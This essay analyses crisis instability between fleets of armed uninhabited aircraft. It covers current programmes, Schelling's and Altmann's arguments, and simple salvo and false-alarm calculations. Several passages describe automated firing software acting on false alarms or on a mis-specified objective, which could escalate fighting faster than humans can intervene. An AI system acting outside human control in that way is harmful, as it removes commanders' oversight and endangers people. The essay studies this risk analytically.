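# Crisis instability between fleets of uninhabited combat aircraft: false alarms, automated reactions and the delegation of firing authority

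## Uninhabited combat aircraft and the meaning of crisis instability

Two hostile states in a political crisis may each keep armed uninhabited aircraft in the air, within missile range of the other's. A fast air-to-air missile, averaging roughly one kilometre per second, covers 30 kilometres in half a minute, which is all the time a person or a program has to detect the launch, determine whether it is real and respond. Some researchers, among them the German physicist Jürgen Altmann, argue that two such fleets could begin a war that neither government chose. A sensor error could look like an attack and trigger a response from one side's software, which would then trigger a response from the other's. If an order from the ground would arrive too late, commanders also have a reason to let the aircraft fire without one. Nothing of the kind has happened so far, and these aircraft are only now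 entering service.

### What the aircraft are

An uninhabited combat aircraft is an armed, reusable aircraft with no one on board. It may fly under remote control, under the control of its own software, or under a combination of the two. Military writers also call it an "unmanned combat aerial vehicle", and the US Air Force calls its newest ones Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA. "Loyal wingman" is the popular name for the kind that accompanies a crewed fighter.

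Taken literally, the definition covers the MQ-9 Reaper, a propeller-driven American drone in service since 2007. The Reaper matters less to the argument because it is slow and a crew on the ground flies it. It would be a poor choice for a surprise raid on a defended air base. The newer aircraft are jets, several with shapes that weaken their radar echo, and some carry air-to-air missiles.

Methods of control vary. In an American test that Airforce Technology described, the pilot of a crewed F-22 fighter gave an uncrewed YFQ-44A broad tactical commands, and its onboard software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat. China's GJ-11 seems closer to the older practice of remote piloting. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* cites Chinese state television as saying that operators control the entire flight from a ground cabin that a transport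 aircraft can carry to the front.

A one-way attack drone, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, destroys itself when it hits its target, as a missile does, so launching either one is already an attack. An uninhabited combat aircraft can take off with missiles aboard, patrol for hours, turn back, refuel and fly again the next day without attacking anyone. To a radar operator across the border, a patrol and the first minutes of a raid may look the same. Most of the problems described in the later argument start from this ambiguity.

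### Programmes at the end of 2026

The United States has published the largest plans. On 17 June 2026 its air force gave production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42A Vengeance and to Anduril for the FQ-44A Fury. Many reports still use the older names, YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. General Atomics explains in *U.S. Air Force Awards GA-ASI Production Contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026) that the "Y" marks a prototype, the "F" a fighter and the "Q" an uncrewed aircraft.

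The number of aircraft covered by the first contracts is not public. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade, against a long-term goal of roughly 1,000, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). Airforce Technology adds an intermediate aim of 500 by 2032. Reaching 500 would mean adding some 350 aircraft in two or three years, so the larger numbers are only goals for now. The Air Force first asked Congress for money to buy these aircraft, as well as develop them, in its fiscal 2027 budget request, which includes $996.5 million for procurement.

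The YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert in July 2026, and the YFQ-42A launched one from its internal weapons bay in November, as DefenseScoop reported in *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Each missile was real, but its target existed only as data. The shots therefore showed that aircraft, data link and weapon work together, but not that the aircraft can find and hit an opponent that manoeuvres, jams and shoots back.

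The July test gives some idea of how much of an engagement software can already handle. New Atlas reported in *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* that the onboard computer searched for the target, locked on and worked out an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground then gave the order to fire, and the computer released the missile. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), only a human operator may decide to release a weapon.

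Later that month ground crews in Nevada practised refuelling the YFQ-44A, loading it with inert missiles and launching it again. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reported that they also assessed what it would take to operate from dispersed and forward locations. Dispersal can reduce crisis instability because aircraft spread across many small sites are harder to destroy on the ground. Forward basing can have the opposite effect, since it puts the aircraft closer to the opponent and cuts the warning time on both sides.

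The two types were due to join their first large exercise, Emerald Flag, in Florida in December 2026. UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to Florida's Emerald Flag exercise*, summarising the specialist site The War Zone, reported that two aircraft of each type had left Nevada for it, a flight of about 1,785 miles (2,870 kilometres). The distance gives some indication of their range, because they cannot yet refuel in the air. According to La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026), they were to work with crewed F-16s, F-22s and F-35s through a complete engagement: find a threat, share its track, confirm that it is a valid target, assign a shooter and attack, with human authorisation where required. The Air Force told DefenseScoop before the exercise that it would release only limited details afterwards.

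China got further sooner, though it has published less. Its air force announced in November 2025 that the GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing, had entered service, according to the defence publisher Janes as cited in Rzeczpospolita's *Chiny stworzyły drona stealth do niszczenia obrony przeciwlotniczej Tajwanu i Indii*. Chinese television has since reported that the aircraft hit its target with the first weapon in its first live-fire strike. The two operators, both women, said in an account retold by Rzeczpospolita that clouds hid the target on one pass and that they identified and attacked it on the next, so people made the decision to attack. How many GJ-11s exist and how much they can do without an operator remain secret.

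Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* reports that a naval version, the GJ-21, took off from and landed on the assault ship Sichuan in late October 2026. In the same article, the Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping said that drones able to accompany fighters as genuine wingmen in air combat were still under development. His admission is more credible than the article's praise because Global Times is a state newspaper with a strong incentive to promote Chinese weapons.

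Türkiye has the Kızılelma, a jet that weighs 8.5 tons at take-off. Its maker, Baykar, announced that three had entered active service after 600 test and training sorties, but did not say when they were delivered or which branch received them. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye becomes 1st to add unmanned fighter jet to military inventory* called this a world first, which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese announcement of November 2025. The claim could still be correct if "fighter" means an aircraft that fights other aircraft. Chinese television describes the GJ-11 as a strike aircraft with weapons against surface targets, while the Kızılelma hit a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile in November 2025. Hitting a physical target in flight is also a harder test than the American shots at digital ones.

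Australia's aircraft is the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there. Arthur (2026), in *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones*, reported that eight were in testing, that the aircraft first fired a missile in December 2025, and that ten were planned to be operational by 2028. The Ghost Bat has since released a guided bomb, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026).

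Russia has flown the S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy flying wing, since 2019. One crashed in eastern Ukraine in October 2024, apparently after a Russian fighter shot it down. It is unclear whether any regular Russian unit operates the type.

By December 2026, only the Chinese and Turkish aircraft had been publicly described as in service, and the Turkish claim came from the manufacturer and covered three aircraft. The American aircraft were in early production and testing, and the Australian aircraft were in testing. "In service" does not mean that armed aircraft stand ready around the clock or patrol a contested border.

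No public report describes two such fleets facing each other. In the closest cases, only one side had uninhabited aircraft. Satellite photographs showed three GJ-11s at Shigatse in Tibet, near India, in August and September 2025, when India had no comparable aircraft in service. The Ghost Bat flew with American F-35s in the western Pacific in the summer of 2026, but this was an allied training exercise, which AVweb covered in *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*.

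### Crisis instability and the terms around it

*Crisis instability* is a condition in which the forces facing each other give either side a reason to attack quickly during a crisis. Suppose two neighbours each park their whole jet fleet in the open at two bases, within range of the other's missiles. Both know that whoever strikes first will destroy most of the other's fleet on the ground. Each side risks losing its own jets if it waits, so it has a reason to strike first even if neither government wants a war. If both moved their jets into shelters or spread them over thirty airfields, they would have less reason to hurry, even if their dispute remained just as bitter.

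*Preemption* means attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack. A government preempts if it sees enemy jets taking on fuel and missiles at midnight, expects a raid at dawn and bombs the airfield at three. The belief may be wrong, and often the attacker cannot find out in time. A *false alarm*, a warning of attack when no attack is under way, can create this belief. For example, an infrared sensor may pick up sunlight on the edge of a cloud, and the software may classify the flash as a missile launch. *Launch on warning* is the policy of firing back when one detects an attack, before its weapons arrive. An air force with this policy launches its missiles as soon as radar shows incoming ones, to avoid losing them on the ground, so a false alarm can lead it to fire on an enemy that has not attacked.

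When both sides have fast machines, a *feedback loop* may form, in which each side's reaction triggers the other's next reaction. For example, one drone switches its radar to the mode that guides missiles, an opposing drone turns towards it and does the same, and the first drone treats the turn as hostile. A *flash war* would be fighting that such interacting systems start or widen faster than people can intervene, such as an exchange of forty missiles that ends before the duty officer can respond. The name echoes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and up again within minutes.

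Strategists distinguish two ways that fighting can grow without anyone planning it. *Accidental escalation* comes from an act that nobody with authority intended, such as an unauthorised shot or a malfunction that releases a missile over the border. *Inadvertent escalation* comes from a deliberate act that affects the other side in a way the actor did not foresee. For example, a commander moves a patrol 20 kilometres forward to get a better radar picture, and the opponent takes it for the start of an attack. A machine that follows its rules and fires at a threat that is not there is harder to classify. Officers approved the rule, but none of them wanted that shot, so it counts as accidental. If the other government then retaliates deliberately and sets off more fighting than it expected, that escalation is inadvertent. Better wiring and software can help prevent accidental escalation but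 do little to prevent the inadvertent kind.

*Control delay* is the time from an event at the aircraft until the aircraft receives a human's command about it. It includes transmission in both directions and the time a person needs to perceive and decide. If pictures take one second to reach the operator, the operator needs six seconds to understand them and decide, and the order takes another second to return, the delay is eight seconds. In that time, two jets approaching each other at a combined 600 metres per second get nearly five kilometres closer. *Delegation of firing authority* is permission, given in advance, for a subordinate or a machine to fire without asking again. A general who tells a patrol that it may shoot at anything crossing a certain line before morning has delegated, whether the patrol consists of people or software.

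With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each attack, as the supervisor did in the American test of July 2026. Officials use the phrase more loosely. Pacific Air Forces' *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* promises a human in the loop "for all critical decisions", without listing which decisions are critical. With a *human on the loop*, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. The usual example is a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, with a sailor ready to switch it off. The difference matters more as time runs short, because if the person does nothing, the machine fires only in the second arrangement.

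Crisis instability concerns what states are tempted to do in a crisis with the forces they already have, whereas an arms race is a build-up over years in which each rival responds to the other. Two states can compete hard in missile submarines and remain fairly safe in a crisis, because neither can find and sink the other's submarines. States that have stopped buying aircraft can still be in danger if the few they own are exposed and close together. The American goal of 1,000 aircraft and the secrecy over Chinese numbers may well feed an arms race. A treaty that capped both fleets at 200 would slow that race, but it would barely reduce the crisis problem if those aircraft still patrolled within half a minute's missile flight of each other.

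### Why the evidence must be indirect

Fleets of uninhabited combat aircraft are new and have never faced each other, so there is no record to show how often they start wars by mistake. Outsiders also cannot test how the fleets would behave. According to Military Times, the US Air Force planned to choose the main supplier of autonomy software for its first aircraft only by summer 2027, so part of what would determine their reactions was not yet settled. China does not publish how independently the GJ-11 can act. Each state may be able to study its own software in simulation, but the argument concerns how two programs that the states wrote in secret from each other would interact for the first time in a crisis.

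A few crises that ended peacefully would be weak evidence that the risk of war by mistake is low. If that risk were one in fifty in each crisis, there would still be about a four in five chance of getting through ten crises without such a war.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Theorists have worked out how mutual fear can make an attack look prudent, and simple calculations give a rough idea of how large the advantage of shooting first, or the rate of false alarms, must be before that fear matters. Engineers have measured the delays between remote aircraft and their controllers. Official rules set out who may authorise a shot, though practice under fire can depart from them. In wargames and experiments, people and language models have made choices about imaginary crises, but those choices had no real consequences for them. Older automated weapons and trading programs have failed in real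 use, but mostly where at most one side was armed. The false alarms of the Cold War are well documented, but they concerned nuclear missiles and allowed minutes, not seconds, for a decision. Since 2019 states have also shot down one another's drones in live confrontations, but most were slower aircraft that people were flying from the ground.

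## The theoretical argument that two watching fleets could start a war by mistake

### Schelling's reciprocal fear

The argument about uninhabited fleets grew out of an older one about nuclear bombers. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both preferred peace could still frighten each other into war. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, and later used it as chapter 9 of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (later edition, Schelling 1980).

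The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that he thinks so, which gives each a reason to fire first in self-defence. Even a small temptation to shoot seems bound to grow with every round of this reasoning.

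Schelling built a simple game to check whether each side's fear of the other's fear adds to the danger, and at first he found that it did not. Each side scores 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim. Each side also has some probability *P* of attacking when it should not, perhaps because a leader is irrational or because somebody sends off the bombers by mistake, and both sides know these probabilities. Waiting is the better choice as long as the opponent's *P* is below 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, a government should keep waiting until the chance of a senseless attack by the other side reaches 50 per cent. Below that limit both sides wait, however much each worries about the other's fear. If either side's *P* goes over the limit, both attack.

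The spiral returns if people act on nerves. The householder's fright makes him more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar more, and so on. Schelling also found a version that involves no emotion, and this one matters more for machines. A warning system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. With the same equipment, operators can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. When a government thinks an attack has become more likely, it sensibly demands less evidence before it retaliates. That raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, so the other government has a reason to lower its own standard of evidence too.

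How far the risk rises depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose that for every extra percentage point of danger from the opponent, each government accepts half a point more risk of its own mistaken attack. If one side's risk initially rises by one point, the other's rises by half a point, which adds a quarter of a point to the first side's risk. The next round adds a sixteenth, and the first side's total increase settles at about 1.3 points. If each government responds with 0.9 of a point instead, the total is more than five points. If each responds with a full point, the increase has no limit in the model.

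Schelling noticed that an opponent's alertness can also reduce the danger. An alert opponent is harder to surprise, so attacking him by mistake would have worse consequences, and a careful government may demand more evidence before it attacks. In the following chapter he added that if both sides' forces could survive an attack and still strike back, neither side would be strongly tempted to attack first or need to react so quickly to a possible false alarm.

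### From bombers to uninhabited fleets

The German physicist Altmann came to the subject through military nanotechnology. In a 2004 article on it, he and Mark Gubrud included armed uninhabited vehicles among the technologies that states should restrict in advance. By 2013 Altmann was describing a crisis in which two armed fleets meet at short distance and watch each other on high alert. Because a coordinated attack could destroy many of the opponent's vehicles, either side might shoot at any sign of such an attack, even a false one. The two sides' warning and attack systems could then react to each other and escalate to war. Altmann thought this was most likely if the vehicles attacked without a human decision, but that nervous operators controlling them remotely could also start a war.

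In *Speed Kills* (2016), Altmann and the German political scientist Frank Sauer shifted the focus to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They imagined two opposing swarms, groups of aircraft that coordinate their movements through software, and argued that one could wipe out the other within the flight time of its missiles, which they put at seconds. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), they developed their earlier comparison with the Cold War and explained more fully why nobody could stop such an exchange once it had begun.

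Altmann and Sauer both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and they wrote these pieces in support of a ban. The literature is also small. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) described the strategic effects of autonomous weapons as relatively unexamined. Some of what Altmann and Sauer write concerns cheap drones a few tens of centimetres across and applies only partly to jets that weigh several tons and carry a handful of missiles.

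For two fleets of uninhabited combat aircraft, the argument has seven premises:

1. In a crisis, both fleets patrol within missile range of each other.
2. A coordinated first salvo could destroy much of the opposing fleet.
3. The side under attack has only seconds of warning.
4. Sensors and software make mistakes. Sun glint can look like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre can look like the start of an attack, and equipment can malfunction.
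5. Because a person would respond too late, software chooses the reaction, and it has permission to fire.
6. Each state keeps its control software secret, so nobody can test beforehand how the two programs will behave together.
7. No authority stands above both states with the power to halt the exchange.

Suppose the fleets are 30 kilometres apart, and software on side A mistakes a flash of sunlight for a missile launch. If the software turns its aircraft away, nobody has fired, but side B's sensors detect several aircraft turning abruptly together, which is one of the signs that can cause a false alarm. If side A's software fires instead, side B detects real missiles, so its alarm and every alarm after it are correct. A single mistake is therefore enough to begin the exchange, and better sensors on side B would only let it detect the missiles sooner.

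Few of these premises come from physics alone. Missile speed and distance determine the warning time, and no sensor is perfect, although a better one makes both kinds of error rarer. Governments decide how close together the fleets patrol and whether to tell each other anything about their software, and they have never created an authority that could order both sides to stop. Designers and commanders choose what the software may do when it detects a launch. They also influence how much damage a first salvo could cause, because they can equip aircraft with decoys, spread the aircraft out and keep some in reserve.

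The premise about testing is partly political and partly technical. Altmann and Sauer argue that even if two rivals exchanged their programs, nobody could work through every possible outcome beforehand. They are probably right, but engineers could still run their own software against thousands of simulated opponents and remove the most dangerous reactions they found. The size of the remaining risk would be unknown, but it would probably be smaller than without such testing.

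Altmann and Sauer argue that even if the dangerous features are mostly a matter of choice, competition will push states towards automated firing, because a side that waits for a human command gives the other a few seconds' advantage. They cite Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, who said in March 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, except for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. A missile fight at 30 kilometres comes close to that exception because it leaves people so little time to react. Work also said that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

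Even under this pressure, it is not obvious that software should fire back. Altmann and Sauer write only that it might evade or "possibly" counter-attack. If the incoming missile can already steer itself, destroying the aircraft that launched it will not save the target. Firing at once mainly lets the threatened aircraft use its missiles before it loses them. That benefit is large if the enemy's first salvo would leave the aircraft's owner with almost nothing, and small if many other aircraft would survive to respond later.

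### Scharre's flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes a similar danger but puts less weight on the positions of the two fleets. The "Flash War" part of his book *Army of None* includes chapters on the arms race in speed and on autonomy in cyberspace. In a 2018 article on the CNAS website, he compared war with financial markets. Exchanges can suspend trading when automated programs drive prices out of control, as they did in 2010, but no similar mechanism exists on the battlefield.

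Scharre's mechanism is the interaction of fast programs that nobody can interrupt, which could happen between computer networks with no aircraft or missiles involved. If two governments moved their patrols 200 kilometres apart, they would remove most of the danger that Altmann describes, but Scharre would still worry about their other automated systems. Altmann, however, explains more clearly why a program would have permission to fire: its owner expects to lose the fleet by waiting. Fast interaction can make a fight grow quickly, but it does not by itself explain why officers would have written a rule that lets the fight start.

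### Would armed forces field weapons they cannot control?

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz examined how autonomous weapons might affect deterrence and crises by acting faster and reducing human control. But in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he points out that many of the frightening scenarios require armed forces to behave against their own interests. Armed forces want their systems to work, and a weapon with large safety flaws does not work well. They also test new equipment and like to keep full control of their weapons. The difficulty of validating artificial intelligence in critical systems, he writes, is already one of the main obstacles to its adoption by the American military.

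This objection is serious because generals have at least as much reason as peace researchers to fear a drone that might start a war by itself. Altmann and Sauer accept part of it, noting that the risk of machines destroying their own side's forces at high speed gives armed forces a reason to keep people involved in the decision.

But Horowitz is writing mainly about nuclear weapons. He says trust matters much more there than in the testing of ordinary weapons, so his argument should be weaker for a jet with two air-to-air missiles. Even careful testing of each fleet also cannot rule out a runaway exchange, because two fleets that each work exactly as their owners intended may still escalate when they interact.

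Commanders can also abandon their caution quickly. Altmann and Sauer observe that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one may be a single software setting. An air force could require human approval for ten years and then drop the requirement at the height of a crisis, when its officers have the least time to think about what might go wrong.

In the same article, Horowitz also writes that fear of losing quickly in a faster conventional war could push states towards launch on warning and delegating authority in advance. He says that no empirical evidence yet exists to decide between the optimistic and pessimistic arguments. At a seminar that NTI's *Risky Business* summarised, he described autonomy in conventional forces as a potentially large risk to crisis stability, and noted that a country fighting at machine speed can also lose faster. Horowitz, Scharre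 and Velez-Green (2019) warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that unintended escalation could become more likely because of the need to fight at machine speed and because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about when states will remain cautious. Horowitz expects nuclear-armed states to take fewer risks with artificial intelligence if they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. By extension, an air force with a sheltered and dispersed fleet should feel less pressure to delegate firing authority. Uninhabited combat aircraft are now at the early stage of a technology when he expects overconfidence to be greatest, before users have learned its limits.

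### Could machines be more patient than pilots?

Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines would show more restraint than people. Altmann and Sauer report this argument, citing the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. A machine feels no fear or stress and has no instinct of self-preservation, so it can delay returning fire. In a crisis, an air force could program its aircraft never to fire on a sensor warning alone and accept that it would lose some of them in a real surprise attack. Commanders would find it much harder to ask a pilot to wait and see whether a reported missile was real.

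Schelling's seagull problem is the best reply to the argument that machines will show restraint because they feel no fear. His warning system feels no fear either, but the spiral still develops because frightened governments change how much evidence they require. If officers set a program to fire at a 60 per cent probability of attack, it will fire at that threshold. The supporters of restraint also had a different situation in mind. Holding fire in a street may save civilians and lose one robot, whereas a fleet that holds its fire may lose most of its aircraft within a minute.

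Still, this objection weakens the argument more than the others do. It shows that short warning does not force anyone to automate firing, since the aircraft have no crew who would die if the software waited. Altmann and Sauer can answer that states may refuse to wait anyway, and they may be right. In that case, however, the danger comes from how many aircraft commanders are willing to lose, and they could decide to accept more losses.

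A related objection is that the owner of an uninhabited aircraft has less to save by shooting first, because if an opponent shoots it down, there is no dead pilot and no prisoner to parade on television. This is true of a single aircraft, but a government may feel differently about losing a whole fleet, especially if its crewed fighters and air bases depend on that fleet for protection.

Low losses also encourage governments to take risks. Altmann and Sauer argue that unmanned systems lower the political risk of using force, particularly for democracies, by keeping soldiers out of danger. They add that large numbers of cheap weapons that are hard to defend against would make a planned surprise attack more attractive, although they concede that a low price alone does not make anyone more likely to use a weapon. A government that would never send pilots within 30 kilometres of a hostile patrol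 might send drones there. It would have less reason to panic over each aircraft but would create more encounters in which panic could start, and it is not possible to tell from theory which effect is larger.

### When only one side has such aircraft

Altmann and Sauer write that the mechanism would not take effect against an opponent without autonomous weapons. This limit excludes almost every present confrontation. An automated fleet could still fire at a crewed patrol by mistake and kill people, but the response would have to come from pilots and their commanders, who might hesitate or ask for orders, and the exchange would slow to human speed.

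The limit may be slightly too strict. A feedback loop at machine speed needs automatic reactions on both sides, but not matching equipment. An air-defence battery on the ground in automatic mode could respond to a drone's missile as quickly as another drone could. Two identical fleets would not form this loop if people on both sides had to approve every shot, but they could still form the slower loop that Altmann described in 2013, in which frightened operators react to each other's movements.

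### From a skirmish to a war

Suppose that, in the worst case, forty missiles destroy twenty aircraft in a minute. This skirmish between machines would soon end by itself, because each aircraft carries only a few missiles and the survivors would have little left to fire. It would become a war between states only if other automated weapons were also fired or people decided to continue.

In 2016 Altmann and Sauer allowed that the shooting might begin on a small scale, but they said little about how it would then escalate uncontrollably from crisis to war. Schelling's model does not explain this either, because he had all-out war in mind and explicitly set it apart from "a border scrape". In his nuclear case, nobody would be left to complain about a broken agreement or pay compensation for it, whereas after a skirmish between drones a government can protest, apologise, pay for the wreckage or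 pretend that nothing happened.

A clash between the fleets would lead to war most directly if it killed people. The United States plans to fly uninhabited aircraft with crewed fighters, so pilots could die in the first minute. A missile could also miss its target and hit a town. A government that lost citizens would be under much stronger pressure to retaliate than one that lost only machines.

Governments could also mistake an accident for an attack. If a software fault made twelve aircraft fire together, it would look very much like a deliberate attack to the other side. The side that fired could explain that it was an accident, but a deliberate attacker would say the same, so its opponent would have little reason to believe the explanation.

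A third possibility is that the skirmish leaves one side exposed. If it has lost most of the aircraft watching and guarding its border, its leaders may fear that bombers will come next. They must then decide whether to strike the enemy's bases immediately. This is Schelling's problem again, but now people are making the choice. They will feel even more pressure to hurry if they also believe that the enemy's conventional weapons threaten their nuclear forces or command posts, a threat that Altmann and Sauer fear swarms could pose.

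These decisions would normally take longer than the flight of an air-to-air missile. Leaders might have minutes or hours to examine recordings, telephone the other capital and recall their remaining aircraft. How much that time helps depends on the orders already in force. If surviving aircraft and nearby air-defence batteries still have permission to fire, a leader who wants to end the fighting must get a new command to them before the next alarm.

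## Calculating the incentive to shoot first and the rate of false alarms

The pressure two such fleets would put on each other depends on how much a first salvo destroys, how much harm a war would do, how often sensors err and how readily each side reacts to the other. There seems to be no published model that combines these factors for uninhabited aircraft. Analysts have worked out the parts separately, for warships, nuclear bombers and sensors, and their formulas are simple enough to apply to two imaginary fleets. The inputs for these fleets are all assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

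### What a first salvo is worth

Suppose each side has 20 aircraft, each carrying two missiles, and each missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. Side A fires first and aims two missiles at every aircraft on side B. Each aircraft has a 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, chance of surviving both, so on average five of the 20 remain. Those five fire their ten missiles at ten different aircraft and destroy an average of five. Side A ends with 15 aircraft and side B with five. If both sides fire at the same moment, each ends with five.

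The method comes from naval warfare. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, treated a modern sea battle as an exchange of missile salvos, because the older equations for continuous gunfire no longer fitted. His basic equation for side B's losses is

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

where A and B are the numbers of ships, α is the number of well-aimed missiles that each of A's ships fires, b₃ is the number of incoming missiles that each of B's ships can destroy, and b₁ is the number of hits that disable one of them. For the imaginary aircraft, α is 1 (two missiles, of which one on average is accurate), b₃ is 0 and b₁ is 1, so side B would lose all 20. The equation treats the accurate missiles as if each found a different target. In practice chance would put two good missiles on one aircraft and none on another, which is why five survive.

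Chance also makes averages a poor guide. *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* (Armstrong, 2005) added random variation to the equations and worked through a battle between two fleets of six ships. Under the original equations, both sides lost every ship. The new result had the same centre but a standard deviation of about 2.2 ships, so one side might keep several ships while the other lost everything. In the aircraft example, side B has between three and seven survivors about four times in five. A commander who counts on destroying 15 aircraft has roughly a one in ten chance of facing eight or more survivors.

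Now suppose that side B detects the launch and fires all its missiles before A's arrive. The result is again five against five, so A gains nothing by surprise. Firing early raises A's losses from five to 15 but saves none of B's aircraft, because five survive either way. The main benefit of firing early is therefore deterrence, which works only if A knows beforehand that B would do it.

The risk of that deterrence is that a false alarm could set off B's salvo, sending 40 missiles towards an opponent that has not attacked. If A reacts just as fast, the two sides lose 30 aircraft in total because of one sensor error.

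The reward for surprise shrinks quickly if the missiles are less accurate. With a hit chance of 25 per cent, firing first leaves side A with 14 or 15 aircraft and firing together leaves it with 11, so surprise saves about three aircraft instead of ten. Reserves also reduce the reward, from ten aircraft to five if both sides keep half their aircraft out of range. Hughes found a related effect for ships, where the stronger fleet can be less sure of winning as striking power grows relative to the ability to survive.

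He did not claim that such equations could predict a battle. A thesis he cites tested simple models against historical sea battles, and the models reproduced the results well when the analyst entered who had fired, when, and how accurately. No model, however detailed, could do so without that information, and nobody has it for fleets that have never fought.

### How much suspicion justifies firing

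A side that fears an attack has to weigh the cost of striking needlessly against the cost of waiting too long. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, reduced this decision to one number for nuclear forces. He called it the critical risk, the believed probability of an enemy attack at which striking first and waiting look equally good:

critical risk = (peace − strike first) / (peace − struck first)

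Each term is the value of an outcome to the side making the decision. In the aircraft example, peace leaves that side with 20 aircraft, striking first with 15 and being struck first with 5. Let *C* be the harm war does beyond the loss of aircraft, measured in aircraft, so that *C* = 85 means the government would give up 85 aircraft to avoid that harm. Striking first is then worth 15 − *C*, being struck first is worth 5 − *C*, and the critical risk is (5 + *C*)/(15 + *C*).

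If *C* is zero, the critical risk is one third. It rises to a half when *C* is 5, to 0.8 when *C* is 35 and to 0.9 when *C* is 85. A program instructed to save as much of the fleet as possible would therefore attack when it estimated the chance of an imminent attack at one in three. A government that also counted the harm done by war, and set *C* at 85, would wait until it was 90 per cent sure. Each would have calculated correctly for its own goal, so testing the program for errors would not reveal the difference.

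The choice of goal can matter even more. *Game Theory in defence applications* (2021), a review of the field, notes that studies of air warfare put particular weight on the value of the targets and of the forces used against them. Suppose designers tell the software to maximise its side's lead in surviving aircraft, instead of the number of its own survivors. Peace gives a lead of zero and a successful first strike gives a lead of ten. Unless the software also subtracts a penalty for war of more than ten aircraft, it will attack even when it puts the chance of an enemy attack at zero.

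Ellsberg's formula assumes that the strike arrives before the enemy fires. Once both sides have missiles in the air, firing no longer saves any of one's own aircraft. The formula therefore applies to a first strike prompted by signs that the enemy is preparing to fire, such as a sudden turn or a change of radar mode, and not to the response to a launch. If a first strike catches the enemy unprepared only half the time, its average result is 10 aircraft instead of 15, and with *C* at zero the critical risk rises from one third to two thirds. If it never catches the enemy unprepared, the critical risk is 1 and no suspicion is strong enough to justify striking first.

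Schelling concluded from the same logic that a government should sometimes want to reduce its own capacity for surprise attack, even at its own expense, because an opponent that fears surprise less is less likely to attack. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on their common vault, and argued that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

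Where a government places its weapons can change the critical risk on both sides. Ellsberg gave the example of American medium-range missiles at exposed sites in Europe, which would do much more damage if the United States struck first than if they had to survive a Soviet strike. The Soviet Union would have more to fear from waiting, and the United States would have more to gain from going first, so less suspicion would tempt either of them to strike. Armed aircraft parked in the open near a border would have a similar effect. Ellsberg called the method "at most, ... a machine for asking useful questions".

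*C* is the least reliable number in the formula, because nobody can say how many aircraft a war is worth, and the figure would change as a crisis developed. The forces that fight over a territory may also affect the chance of nuclear war, as *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* assumes in its model of deterrence. A larger fleet could then improve a state's position in a conventional fight while making that fight more dangerous.

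### Why most alarms would be false

The critical risk is useful only if the decision-maker knows how likely an attack is after an alarm. A sensor that detects 99 per cent of real attacks can still be wrong almost every time it gives a warning if real attacks are rare.

Suppose each of the 20 aircraft in a fleet checks for an attack once a second and wrongly reports one in every million checks. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the fleet makes 1.728 million checks and produces about 1.7 false alarms a day. Suppose also that a real attack comes on one day in 1,000 and always triggers one alarm. Over 1,000 days the fleet would report 1,728 false attacks and one real one, so the chance that any one alarm is real is 1/1,729, or about 0.06 per cent. If the aircraft fired at every alarm, the fleet would first fire by mistake after about 14 hours on average. With two such fleets facing each other, the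 first mistaken launch by either side would come after about seven hours.

Even a program designed only to preserve its own aircraft should not shoot first on an alarm of this kind, because that would require at least a one in three chance that the alarm is real. In a crisis where a real attack came on one day in ten, an alarm would still be real only about 5 per cent of the time. Real attacks would have to come on about six days in seven for the chance to reach one in three.

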